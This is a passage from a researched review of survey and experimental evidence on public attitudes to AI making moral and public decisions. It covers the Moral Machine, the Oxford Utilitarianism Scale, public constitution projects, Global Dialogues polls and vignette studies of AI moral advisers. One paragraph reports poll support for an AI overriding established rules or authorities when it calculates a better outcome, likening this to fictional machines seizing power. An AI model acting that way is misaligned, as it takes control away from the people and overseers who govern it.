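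A widely shared preference can also conflict with official policy. In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving said that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, but it left open whether a car could sacrifice a few people to save more. The rule against considering age conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the data. Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children under such a rule, though they do not conclude that governments should give way.

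### What a forced choice can distort

The Moral Machine's respondents were self-selected, and many came because the site had spread online. Awad and colleagues describe the sample as close to the Internet-connected, tech-savvy people who might buy driverless cars early, and they say that governments should not treat the results as the final word. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians* notes that the map of respondents has large gaps in Africa, South America, Asia and the Middle East. One executive told the broadcaster that cows are sacred in a few Asian countries, so even the preference for humans over animals may be less simple there than it looks. Still, countries that were culturally closer to the United States in a separate survey of values also gave answers more similar to American ones on the site (a correlation of 0.49), a pattern that pure noise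 would not produce.

The site also gave visitors no way to say that a feature should not count. Someone who thought a car should ignore social status still had to choose whether it killed the executive or the homeless man. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option to treat the two sides equally, and most people chose it for features such as gender, age and social status. Their result suggests that part of the apparent support for ranking people came from the design of the question. An AI system trained on the original responses might therefore discriminate in ways that most respondents would reject.

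Critics often call the dilemmas unrealistic, because a real car would not know for certain who would die or who was a doctor. Awad and colleagues concede that this certainty is technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. They also argue that people should agree on the rules beforehand, however rare such crashes are. This is debatable as advice to car makers, because earlier braking may save more people than better rules about whom to hit. The objection is weaker when the survey is used as evidence about values, since people who plan hospitals and vaccination programmes regularly choose between groups of people.

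But those planners choose between ways of causing or allowing harm, and in the crash somebody dies whatever the car does. A later study with several of the same researchers, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020), used the older trolley problems. In one version, a person diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. Participants in every country were more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man, although the numbers of lives were the same. The share of people who would accept each sacrifice varied by country. So people's agreement that five lives outweigh one is weak evidence of which methods they would accept for saving the five.

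### Helping strangers and harming them

The terms *instrumental harm* and *impartial beneficence* come from psychological research on this difference. Kahane, Everett and colleagues argue in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017) that trolley problems measure attitudes to instrumental harm but largely ignore impartial beneficence, although utilitarianism requires both. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Psychopaths, for example, tend to be more willing than other people to push the man, even though they are not altruistic.

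The researchers wrote the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure the two attitudes separately. They began with 94 statements, asked 11 philosophers to review them, tested 77 on 960 Americans recruited online, and kept nine. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements measure impartial beneficence. One of these is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, since a person can live healthily with one. The other four measure instrumental harm, for example with the statement that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is "a necessary means to helping several other innocent people".

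A correlation of one means that people's scores on the two parts rise and fall exactly together, and zero means that neither score helps predict the other. The correlation was 0.04 in the sample of 960 people and 0.14 in a second sample of 282. Among 81 graduate students and academics in moral philosophy it was 0.75, perhaps because philosophers try to make their views consistent, or because people with consistent views take up philosophy.

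Kahane and colleagues also divided the 282 people into those who scored high and low on each part:

| | Low on instrumental harm | High on instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| **High on impartial beneficence** | 67 | 50 |
| **Low on impartial beneficence** | 118 | 47 |

Of the 117 people who scored high on impartial beneficence, 50 also scored high on instrumental harm, which is not much above the 40 or so expected if the two attitudes were unrelated. The other 67 scored low on instrumental harm. People like them might welcome an AI that sends spare resources to whoever needs them most, but oppose it when it harms a few people to help a larger number. The largest group scored low on both attitudes.

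The two attitudes also went with different personalities. People who felt more concern for others scored higher on impartial beneficence (a correlation of 0.33) and a little lower on instrumental harm (−0.16). People who identified with humanity as a whole showed the same pattern. This counts against the idea that caring more about strangers would make a population accept an altruistic AI's sacrifices. Russell's caring factor counts only welfare, but a real resident who cared more about her neighbours might also mind more about the harm to some of them. However, people who scored high on impartial beneficence judged trolley-style sacrifices somewhat less wrong than other people did.

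The link between impartial beneficence and instrumental harm may not be weak everywhere. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* reports the reliability of a Chinese version of the scale. Reliability is closer to one when answers to different statements are more strongly correlated. It was 0.79 for impartial beneficence, 0.86 for instrumental harm and 0.89 for all nine statements combined. If the two parts had been unrelated, the combined figure would have been only about 0.72. Assuming that answers to each statement varied by similar amounts, the three figures imply a correlation between the parts of roughly 0.7, close to the correlation among the philosophers. The two attitudes may go together in that population, but every statement on the scale is worded so that agreement counts as utilitarian, and a tendency to agree with any statement would produce the same result.

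Both parts of the scale also apply only indirectly to AI. Of the five statements about beneficence, *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* classes three as duties to help, one as a comparison of harming with failing to help, and only one as impartiality itself. The duties are also the respondent's own, so a woman who thinks she ought to give up a kidney need not think that a machine may assign it to somebody else. The statements about harm are extreme. They include torturing an innocent person and temporary political oppression, and someone who rejects both might still let a city close a hospital. In the first sample, 39 per cent scored above the midpoint on beneficence and 27 per cent on harm, and milder statements would probably have raised the figure for harm.

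### Asking the public to write the rules

AI companies have asked the public more directly how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a *constitution*, a list of principles for training a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the organisers sought a roughly representative sample by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform for public deliberation, to submit 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on other people's statements.

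Most statements that people voted on drew wide agreement, but the software also found two groups that tended to vote differently. To choose principles for the constitution, the organisers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement, which favoured statements with support in both. A statement that 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other support scores 0.72. One with 95 per cent support in the first group and 40 per cent in the second scores 0.38, even though it could have a large majority overall if the first group were bigger. This method protects the smaller group, but it also leaves the statements on which people were most divided out of the constitution.

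Two of the omitted statements bear directly on altruistic AI. Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI* lists them among the conflicting statements that did not win agreement across the groups. One would have the AI put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other would have it put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The groups agreed on much about a chatbot's manners and fairness, but not on how to weigh the common good against individual rights, which is the question the hospital closure raises.

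The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own and put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on it and found less social bias than in a model trained on the company's version, with similar performance on language and mathematics. Public input can therefore shape a working model. A chatbot can usually satisfy both of the groups on Polis with a balanced answer, but this is harder with a health budget, because money spent on one group's priorities is not available for the other's.

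The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, covers more countries. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded about 8,000 conversations between them and 21 language models. Participants described their values, chose what to talk about, and rated the models' replies, so the researchers could connect each rating to the person who gave it. The models' ranking depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. A company that collects preferences from one country therefore makes a choice about values before anyone rates a reply. The dataset is limited evidence about sacrifice, because a person who dislikes a reply loses only a little time.

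OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compares public preferences with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A separate AI model then ranked the same replies by applying the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They agreed most on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty, and disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

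The 80 per cent figure measures agreement between participants and one model's interpretation of a company's rules, not agreement among the participants. OpenAI notes that its ranking model had earlier training on human preferences, which could have influenced how it interpreted the Spec. All participants could read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts. Participants judged each reply in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and such weighing is most of what an AI system with a limited budget would have to do.

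A follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked at the reasons behind the rankings. The same participants had rated possible criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and added their own. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants wanted the reply to state a clear moral objection but also to keep a neutral tone and not scold him, which a skilled writer might manage. The criteria for a question about polygyny in rural Senegal would be harder to satisfy, because one called for Islamic context and another for no religious commentary unless the user asked.

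The researchers turned these ratings into a score for each reply and tested it on new replies. For about three in four pairs of replies, the score gave the same order as an averaged ranking of the crowd's preferences. It correctly predicted which reply an individual participant preferred only a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A system that scores well against the average can therefore still disappoint many individuals.

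### Principles, weights and facts

People who want an AI to make different decisions may disagree about a principle, about how much weight to give it, or about the facts. Suppose a city can fund either a programme that would save ten people in their seventies or one that would save seven children. Two residents accept these forecasts and agree that saving more lives is better and that children deserve some priority, but they disagree about how much. One counts each child as 1.2 older people, so the seven children count as 8.4 and this resident would save the ten older people. The other counts each child as 1.6, so the children count as 11.2 and this resident would save them instead.

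The Moral Machine cannot settle such a case, even though it found strong support for both principles. If visitors save the young three times in four, it could mean that three-quarters of them prefer the young slightly, or that they prefer them overwhelmingly. A planner would need to know how many older people each visitor thinks a child is worth. The country clusters also differ mostly in the strength of their preferences, since respondents in different places tended to prefer the same characters.

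People can often compromise on weights. The city could count a child as 1.4 older people, and neither resident would find that monstrous. Compromise is harder if one of them believes, as the German commission did, that age must not count at all, because any weight above one breaks that rule. It is also harder if one of them believes that nobody may harm an innocent person as a means to help others, no matter how many lives it would save.

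Some evidence suggests that people draw on such rules when they object to AI. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether developers should build certain systems, including one that decides who is eligible for government programmes, and why. Participants appealed to rules more often when they rejected a system, for instance by saying that some work needs a human being. The study concerns opinions about AI, and people may cite a principle after they have already taken a dislike to something. Even so, a planner that answered such an objection with a larger estimate of benefits would not be addressing it.

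Disagreement about facts is probably common in real disputes, but these surveys were a poor way to find it because they specified outcomes in advance. Moral Machine scenarios showed exactly who would die, and the Oxford scale similarly stipulates that torture would stop a bomb. Better evidence could in principle reduce disagreement about forecasts.

Support for saving more lives is about as close to universal as anything in these surveys, so an altruistic AI's goal is unlikely to be the main difficulty. People would disagree most sharply about what the system may do to people in pursuit of that goal, and most often about how much each kind of benefit counts. How sharply they disagree about what the system may do depends on how they see the case. Most residents may agree that it should save the larger number if they think of the hospital closure as a crash in which somebody has to die, but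 many of the same people will refuse if they think of it as pushing a man in front of a trolley.

Nobody who answered these questions stood to lose anything, which limits how well their answers predict behaviour. Kahane and colleagues asked participants to imagine a $100 bonus that they could keep or give to a charity in the developing world, with their employer doubling any donation. Those who scored higher on impartial beneficence said they would give more. The researchers also note that the median amount given to charity in Britain is £168 a year, about 0.6 per cent of a median salary of £27,000. Many effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money, pledge at least 10 per cent. Over a third of the Americans who took the scale leaned towards impartial beneficence, and any difference between British and American views is unlikely to be large enough to explain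 why the British figure is so low.

The Moral Machine's characters were also strangers to the visitors judging them. Awad and colleagues left out personal ties, such as a visitor's own child being on the crossing, partly because their earlier American study had found that such ties made little difference to moral preferences. They still expect that preferences may change once driverless cars have killed people whom the public can name.

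## What people say about letting AI decide for them

A person can want a health budget to save as many lives as possible without wanting an AI to spend it. Pollsters have asked about AI in government since at least 2019, and their results look contradictory. In recent international surveys, more than a third of people say that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, yet fewer than one in twenty choose an AI to decide for them.

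IE University in Spain ran some of the early polls, and news reports overstated the support they found for AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019), a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to politicians for making policy decisions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes what appears to be the same poll, in which a quarter favoured "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of their country". A person could favour that and still want politicians to make most decisions. In a later poll, the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with algorithms. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* reported that most Europeans overall supported the idea, but that majorities opposed it in the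 United Kingdom (69 per cent), the Netherlands (56 per cent) and Germany (54 per cent).

### Better than politicians, but not in charge

The Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit that worked with Anthropic on the public's constitution, runs Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys in about 70 countries. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* lists four rounds from 2025, each with about 1,000 participants. One recurring question is whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. Agnew, the project's research director, puts agreement at 37 per cent. It was 38 per cent in the sixth round, according to the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, and 36.6 per cent in the ninth.

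The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025), a review of the year, gives a much higher figure, 58 per cent, for nearly the same statement. That number probably belongs to another question, because the same organisation's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. People can trust chatbots more than their representatives and still distrust both. Someone who rates politicians 1 out of 5 for trust and chatbots 2 would count towards the 58 per cent.

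In the ninth round, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries several questions about how far AI should enter community decisions.

| Statement or role | Share who agreed with it, chose it or were comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| AI helps people understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| AI could make better decisions than elected representatives | 36.6% |
| AI represents my arguments | 26.6% |
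| Common ground that AI identifies becomes the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5% |
| AI attends a meeting in my place | 9.5% |
| AI decides on people's behalf | 3.7% |

About nine in ten or more of those who thought an AI could do better than politicians did not choose one to decide for them. But the 3.7 per cent figure comes from a question about how people would *most* like their community to handle decisions, so it counts only those who ranked an AI decision-maker first. A low share of first choices doesn't show that people would resist an arrangement once it existed. In the same question, only 8.4 per cent chose a human deciding on their behalf, yet many of the other participants live under elected governments that do exactly that, and most of them presumably put up with it.

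In another question in that round, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8 per cent said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said that it should never set a criminal sentence. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, 28 per cent of participants in the 2025 rounds agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. Of all the questions in these surveys, this one comes closest to describing the power that the humanoids and Asimov's Machines took for themselves.

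Algorithm aversion doesn't explain the refusals well, because the same people often preferred a machine's help to a person's. For decisions about spending local taxes or resources, 47.8 per cent of participants in the ninth round wanted AI assistance and 28 per cent wanted human assistance. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed instead that humans should decide because "we humans are the ones affected" and the AI is not. An altruistic objective would not answer this objection, because the closure of the district hospital would not affect the system that ordered it, even if the system's only aim was to save lives.

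The Collective Intelligence Project describes the survey as a structured dialogue, not a nationally representative poll. Participants came from Prolific, an online panel, and 67 per cent were under 35. They also tended to live in cities and use digital technology heavily, so older and less connected people might well give different answers.

### Helping politicians and replacing them

*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports online surveys on the same distinction, conducted in the United Kingdom and Japan in November 2024 with samples closer to the general population. Respondents rated uses of AI from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"), including "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) uses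 two further questions from the same surveys, about routine and complex administrative work. The averages below come from 987 to 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 to 2,157 in Japan.

| Use of AI | UK average | Japan average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
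| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Only routine administration in Japan scored above 3, the middle of the scale. Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest rating to AI taking decisions for politicians, and almost half gave that rating even to AI that only helped politicians. The hospital planner falls between the second and fourth rows. It does complex administrative work under instructions from a council that can overrule it, but it also makes a choice that most people would expect a politician to defend in public.

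These figures exclude anyone who answered "Don't know" or skipped a relevant question, which removed about a quarter of the British sample and a fifth of the Japanese one. People without a firm view may be among those most likely to go along with whatever a government does, and the averages can't show how many there are.

Support might be different if AI had a share of the decision. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent of respondents would approve of a model that gave AI 25 per cent of the weight and politicians 75 per cent. Under that model, the AI could not change the outcome if the politicians voted as a block, but it would decide the outcome if they split 40 to 35. Respondents who approved may have been picturing the first case.

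In a 2026 Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 American adults, 81 per cent wanted both AI and a human doctor to assess medical scans, even if AI had proved more accurate. Another 14 per cent would rely on a human alone and 3 per cent on AI alone, according to The Decoder's report on the poll, *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Quinnipiac did not ask whether people would still want the doctor if that meant a longer wait or more missed tumours.

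In the sixth round of Global Dialogues, about eight in ten participants preferred AI systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical treatment, even if asking made them slower. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, participants also wanted to be able to undo mistakes, and 94 per cent of those who used AI daily at work wanted a person to step in after an error. A personal assistant can ask its one user for permission, but an AI planner that serves a million residents can't get it from each of them, so somebody would have to give it on their behalf.

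People may remain uncomfortable with AI decisions even when the results are good. In the survey experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), some participants read about the tangible benefits of using AI for routine government tasks. They trusted government more but felt less in control than participants who read about purely human management. Others read about the risks of delegating tasks to AI, which strongly affected how much they wanted to delegate. A government that publicised the lives its AI planner had saved could therefore gain trust and still leave residents feeling less in control.

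### Trust in the system and in its owners

Part of the puzzle arises because pollsters ask people to compare AI with politicians, which sets a low standard for people who trust politicians so little. In the sixth round of Global Dialogues, family doctors ranked first for trust and chatbots second, while elected representatives ranked near the bottom, along with civil servants and social media platforms.

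The organisers asked whether people trust chatbots to act in *their* best interests, and most people know chatbots as tools that answer their questions and help with their work. An AI with an altruistic objective would sometimes act against the interests of the person answering the poll. In Russell's example, Harriet might have trusted Robbie completely until he left for Somalia. High trust in chatbots may therefore be trust that they are loyal to the user, which an impartial system wouldn't be.

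People also trust AI chatbots more than the companies that make them. Agnew reports that 56.6 per cent of participants trust AI chatbots and 15.5 per cent distrust them, while 34.6 per cent trust AI companies and 36.9 per cent distrust them. The organisers asked whether companies would "do what is right", which is a little different from acting in the respondent's interests, but the wording alone probably doesn't explain a 22-point gap in trust. A company that built a public planner would choose or at least implement its objective, so people who distrust the company could come to distrust the planner once they thought about who was behind it.

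Americans are particularly doubtful about the motives of AI developers. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 5 per cent thought that organisations representing their interests were leading AI development, and 47 per cent disagreed. CBS News (2026) and YouGov surveyed 2,064 American adults between 13 and 15 May and asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Big majorities named gaining power and replacing human workers. Smaller majorities also named scientific and medical advances and making tasks easier, so many respondents must have believed that the companies had both selfish and public-spirited motives. Two-thirds doubted that government policy would make sure people use AI appropriately.

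If an AI system affected several countries, someone would also have to regulate it across borders. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries between 8 February and 13 May. In the median country, 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI effectively, 35 per cent trusted the United States and 34 per cent trusted the European Union. These answers partly reflect people's general feelings about each power. Among Peruvians, 57 per cent of those with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. About 80 per cent of people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to regulate AI, but no more than about 40 per cent did in Peru, Colombia, Chile, or the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

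The British and Japanese surveys found no sign that people who distrust their government are keener to let AI make its decisions. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were also more willing to let AI take decisions for politicians. In the United Kingdom, Pickering and colleagues found no clear link between trust in government and support for AI taking decisions, but people with more trust were more supportive of AI that helps members of parliament. With age, education and other characteristics held equal, Britons at the top of the seven-point trust scale scored about 0.6 points higher on support for AI that helps members than those at the bottom. Perhaps people who distrust the state also distrust any AI it would buy.

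People's views on AI in government are also related to their ideas about democracy. König (2023) surveyed Germans for *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* and found them sceptical overall about AI in politics. According to Pickering and colleagues' summary of the study, people who wanted citizens to take part in decisions were more sceptical, especially when the AI had more authority, while those who judged a government mainly by its results were more supportive. People with populist views were also sceptical, although they usually have a low opinion of politicians. These findings fit Estlund's distinction between knowing the right answer and being entitled to rule, which many citizens seem to make themselves.

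### Which uses of AI people accept

Most polls cover only a handful of uses of AI, which makes it hard to tell what people are objecting to. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 uses. Its 589 American participants matched the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant saw 12 uses and marked whether each one was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability. They then rated how acceptable each use was, from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

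To predict each use's average rating, the researchers fitted a formula to the other 99 uses, then applied it to the share of people who had ticked each of the five qualities. The five qualities accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation in average ratings. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6 per cent, so a cost-benefit calculation would miss a good part of what people object to.

For the 40 uses by organisations, such as employers, schools and governments, the fitted formula was:

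acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 *R* + 1.05 *B* − 2.27 *D* − 2.62 *U* − 0.99 *A*

Each letter stands for the share of people who ticked risky (*R*), beneficial (*B*), dishonest (*D*), unnatural (*U*) or reduces accountability (*A*). In an invented example, 60 per cent of people call the hospital planner risky, 70 per cent beneficial, 10 per cent dishonest and 50 per cent unnatural, and 60 per cent say it reduces accountability. The formula gives 3.54, a little below the neutral score of 4. If the planner were so successful that everyone saw a benefit, the score would rise only to about 3.86. If half of those who found it unnatural changed their minds instead, the score would rise to about 4.20.

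Benefit predicted acceptance far more strongly for personal uses of AI, where its weight was 2.72, than for organisational uses, where Eriksson and colleagues could not statistically distinguish its weight from zero. The organisational result may be less discouraging than it looks for a system justified by the good it does, because participants ticked a statement that a use benefits "someone", which could mean the company's shareholders. A question about benefits to the public might have predicted acceptance better.

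The 91.4 per cent figure also describes averages. Differences between uses explained only 36.7 per cent of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences between people and from noise. Someone who already dislikes a use may also tick every bad quality on the list. The researchers checked for this by averaging the perceptions of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it, giving both groups equal weight. The five qualities then explained 46.6 per cent of the variation, which is still substantial but about half the headline figure.

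In an earlier study of 71 AI scenarios in Germany, Brauner and colleagues found that perceived risks and benefits explained nearly all the differences in how people valued the scenarios, with benefits mattering more. Eriksson and colleagues think their own results differ because the German scenarios mostly described what AI might do or bring about, whereas theirs described people and organisations choosing to use it. If they are right, a resident could welcome the lives saved and still think the council was wrong to hand the budget to an AI.

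Mun and colleagues found a similar divide between personal and institutional uses. Their participants were more willing to see developers build personal health tools than AI that does a professional's job, and they disagreed more about the professional uses. They were less accepting of personal tools that carried more risk and of professional AI for jobs that required more education.

Experience with AI might change these opinions. In the American study, people with more experience of AI rated its uses as slightly more acceptable (a correlation of 0.22), and the uses people had encountered most often tended to have the highest ratings. But people seek out tools they already approve of, which would produce the same correlations. Between Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll and its 2026 poll, the share of Americans who used AI for research rose from 37 to 51 per cent, but the share who thought AI did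 more harm than good in daily life also rose, from 44 to 55 per cent.

### What the polls leave out

None of these polls asked people whether they would accept a loss so that others could gain more. A question about "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" leaves respondents to imagine the decisions, so one may picture a faster bus timetable and another the cancellation of her pension. The mention of robots may also have lowered support, since a robot making government decisions sounds stranger than software doing so.

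People may also imagine that the losses will fall on somebody else. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 per cent of workers feared that it could make their own job obsolete. If people think about public decisions the same way, a poll taken before the planner announces a hospital closure will overstate support in the district that loses the hospital.

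Quinnipiac found that 65 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their community and 24 per cent were in favour. Opponents mentioned electricity costs, water and noise. Many of them presumably use services that run in data centres elsewhere. The question was about buildings rather than decisions by AI, but it shows how people can respond when they have a specific burden and place in mind.

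People's opinions about AI are also a poor guide to how they will act. Only 21 per cent of the Americans in the Quinnipiac poll trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, yet about half used AI for research. They may check what it tells them, or the convenience may outweigh their doubts. Residents who told a pollster that AI should never set the rules could likewise complain about an AI planner but leave it in place. People may also support AI more in surveys than in elections. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* contrasts the willingness people express in surveys with the 516 votes that a candidate called AI Mayor received in a 2022 election. This is weak evidence, since voters could have rejected a novelty candidate for many reasons, but voting for him would have required little sacrifice. Keeping a planner that has just closed the nearest hospital would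 require much more, and only surveys and experiments that specify what people would have to give up can begin to show how many would accept it.

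## Experiments on how people judge an AI that trades one person's good for another's

People answering a poll have to imagine what an AI would decide. Psychologists avoid this problem by describing a single decision in a short story, or *vignette*, and asking participants to judge whoever made or recommended it. They randomly assign each participant to read that this was either a human or an AI or robot. The story is otherwise the same, so a reliable difference between the two groups' ratings shows how much it matters to people that a machine is involved.

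### Expected to save the most, but not wanted in charge

In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people to judge a human or a robot facing a version of the trolley problem. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) reports that participants thought it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, and far fewer called the robot's sacrifice wrong. They blamed the human considerably more for acting than for not acting, but blamed the robot almost equally for either choice. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz report three further studies in which people blamed robots more for inaction and humans more for action. If this pattern held for the city's health budget, residents might blame an AI planner for keeping the small hospital open while twenty-five people died elsewhere, but forgive a human official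 who did the same.

Other researchers have not always found this difference. In a study by Komatsu and colleagues, people's judgements of wrongness did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a robot, or on whether it acted. In the first study of *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, participants condemned a utilitarian decision more when a creepy-looking robot made it than when a human or an ordinary-looking robot did. A budget system has no physical appearance, so results about robots may not apply to it.

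It is also unclear whether people expect robots to save the most lives or just to act. The trolley problem cannot separate the two, because the only way to save more people is to act. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which a robot had to save either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. Participants judged the robot more favourably when it saved the innocent person, and a web survey of about 19,000 people gave the same result. A planner that counted every life equally, including the lives of those who caused an accident, might therefore disappoint people who had expected it to be "utilitarian".

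People can also expect a machine to save the larger number and still prefer that it did not decide. In nine studies, Bigman and Gray (*People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, 2018) found that people were averse to machines making morally relevant decisions about driving, law, medicine and war. They attribute this partly to a belief that machines lack a complete mind. Participants did not need to see a machine make a mistake, whereas the original kind of algorithm aversion, as *Robo-investment aversion* explains, usually appears after people have seen an algorithm make one.

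Other experiments show similar reluctance. *Hiding Behind Machines* describes a laboratory experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which people strongly resisted delegating tasks to an algorithm when the results would affect someone else. The same review cites a study by Niszczota and Kaszás suggesting that people especially prefer humans to make financial decisions with moral implications.

### Four studies of moral advisers

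Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, examined whether people trust an AI that gives moral advice, and whether that trust depends on the moral principle behind the advice. Their four studies had 2,604 participants in total, all living in the United Kingdom and recruited through the online panel Prolific.

In the first study, 1,008 people each read two dilemmas. In one, killing someone was the means of saving others. Some participants read about a person who could smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding everyone else hiding in the cellar. Others read about a driver who could crash into a motorcyclist to prevent a much deadlier pile-up. In the other dilemma, the death was only a side effect. For example, someone could divert poisonous gas from a room with six patients into a room with one soldier.

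Participants first said what they thought the person in the story should do. Some then read a recommendation from a human expert, and others read one from an AI. Advisers who favoured the sacrifice appealed to the greater good, while those who opposed it said that "killing people is just wrong". The human and the AI gave their reasons in the same words. Participants rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. They also said how willing they were to trust the adviser on other issues, how much they would blame someone who followed the advice, and whether they expected to agree with the adviser in future.

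Participants trusted the AI less than a human who gave identical advice, and they were less willing to rely on it again. They also said they would blame a person more for following the AI's advice than for following a human's. A council that closed a hospital on an AI's recommendation might therefore face more criticism than one that acted on a human expert's. But trust in the AI advisers still tended to be above the middle of the scale.

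Participants were also more likely to favour a sacrifice when the death was a side effect of saving others (about 70 per cent) than when it was the means of saving them (42 per cent). Advisers who recommended a sacrifice gained trust in the side-effect dilemmas and lost it in the others. The hospital closure looks more like a side-effect case, because the city saves the twenty-five people elsewhere by spending the money on their treatment, not through the five extra deaths in the district.

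### When people dislike the advice and when they dislike the adviser

The second study, with 1,030 people, compared instrumental harm with impartial beneficence. Myers and Everett kept the baby and motorcyclist dilemmas as examples of harm and added two dilemmas about helping. In one, an engineer called Janet has planned to spend a week building houses for a charity, but her mother is lonely and housebound after an operation. In the other, Simon can give money he has saved either to a charity that protects children from malaria or to an appeal for a guide dog for a child at his son's school.

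| Participants' own view | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the utilitarian choice | 45% | 21.9% |
| Favoured the other choice | 47% | 66.9% |
| Unsure | 7.1% | 11.2% |

About twice as many people would accept killing one person to save several as would say Janet should leave her mother or Simon should give to the malaria charity. On the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, by contrast, more Americans had leaned towards impartial beneficence than towards instrumental harm. Which attitude looks more popular evidently depends on the examples. Simon may have a strong reason to give to a malaria charity in general, but that reason looks weaker when the alternative is helping a particular child who needs a dog.

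Advisers who gave utilitarian advice lost about the same amount of trust in both kinds of dilemma. Part of that loss could have come from simple disagreement with the advice. Imagine that participants judged advisers only by whether they agreed with them, giving a trust score of 5 if they did and 3 if they didn't. About a quarter of those who had a view on impartial beneficence favoured the utilitarian choice, so the utilitarian adviser would average about 3.5 and the other adviser about 4.5. Opinion on instrumental harm was almost evenly split, so both advisers would average about 4. Disagreement could therefore produce a large gap in trust in the dilemma about Janet's mother, but hardly any in the one about the crying baby.

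Myers and Everett tested this by controlling for how much participants agreed with each adviser. The difference in trust then disappeared in dilemmas about impartial beneficence but remained in those about instrumental harm, where an adviser who recommended the killing lost some trust beyond what disagreement could explain. Agreement was still by far the strongest predictor of trust in both kinds of dilemma.

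These results are fairly encouraging for an AI with altruistic aims. People who think Janet should stay with her mother will trust the AI less for advising her to leave, but they do not seem to distrust it for being impartial. They do trust an adviser less, whether human or artificial, if it is willing to harm people for the greater good.

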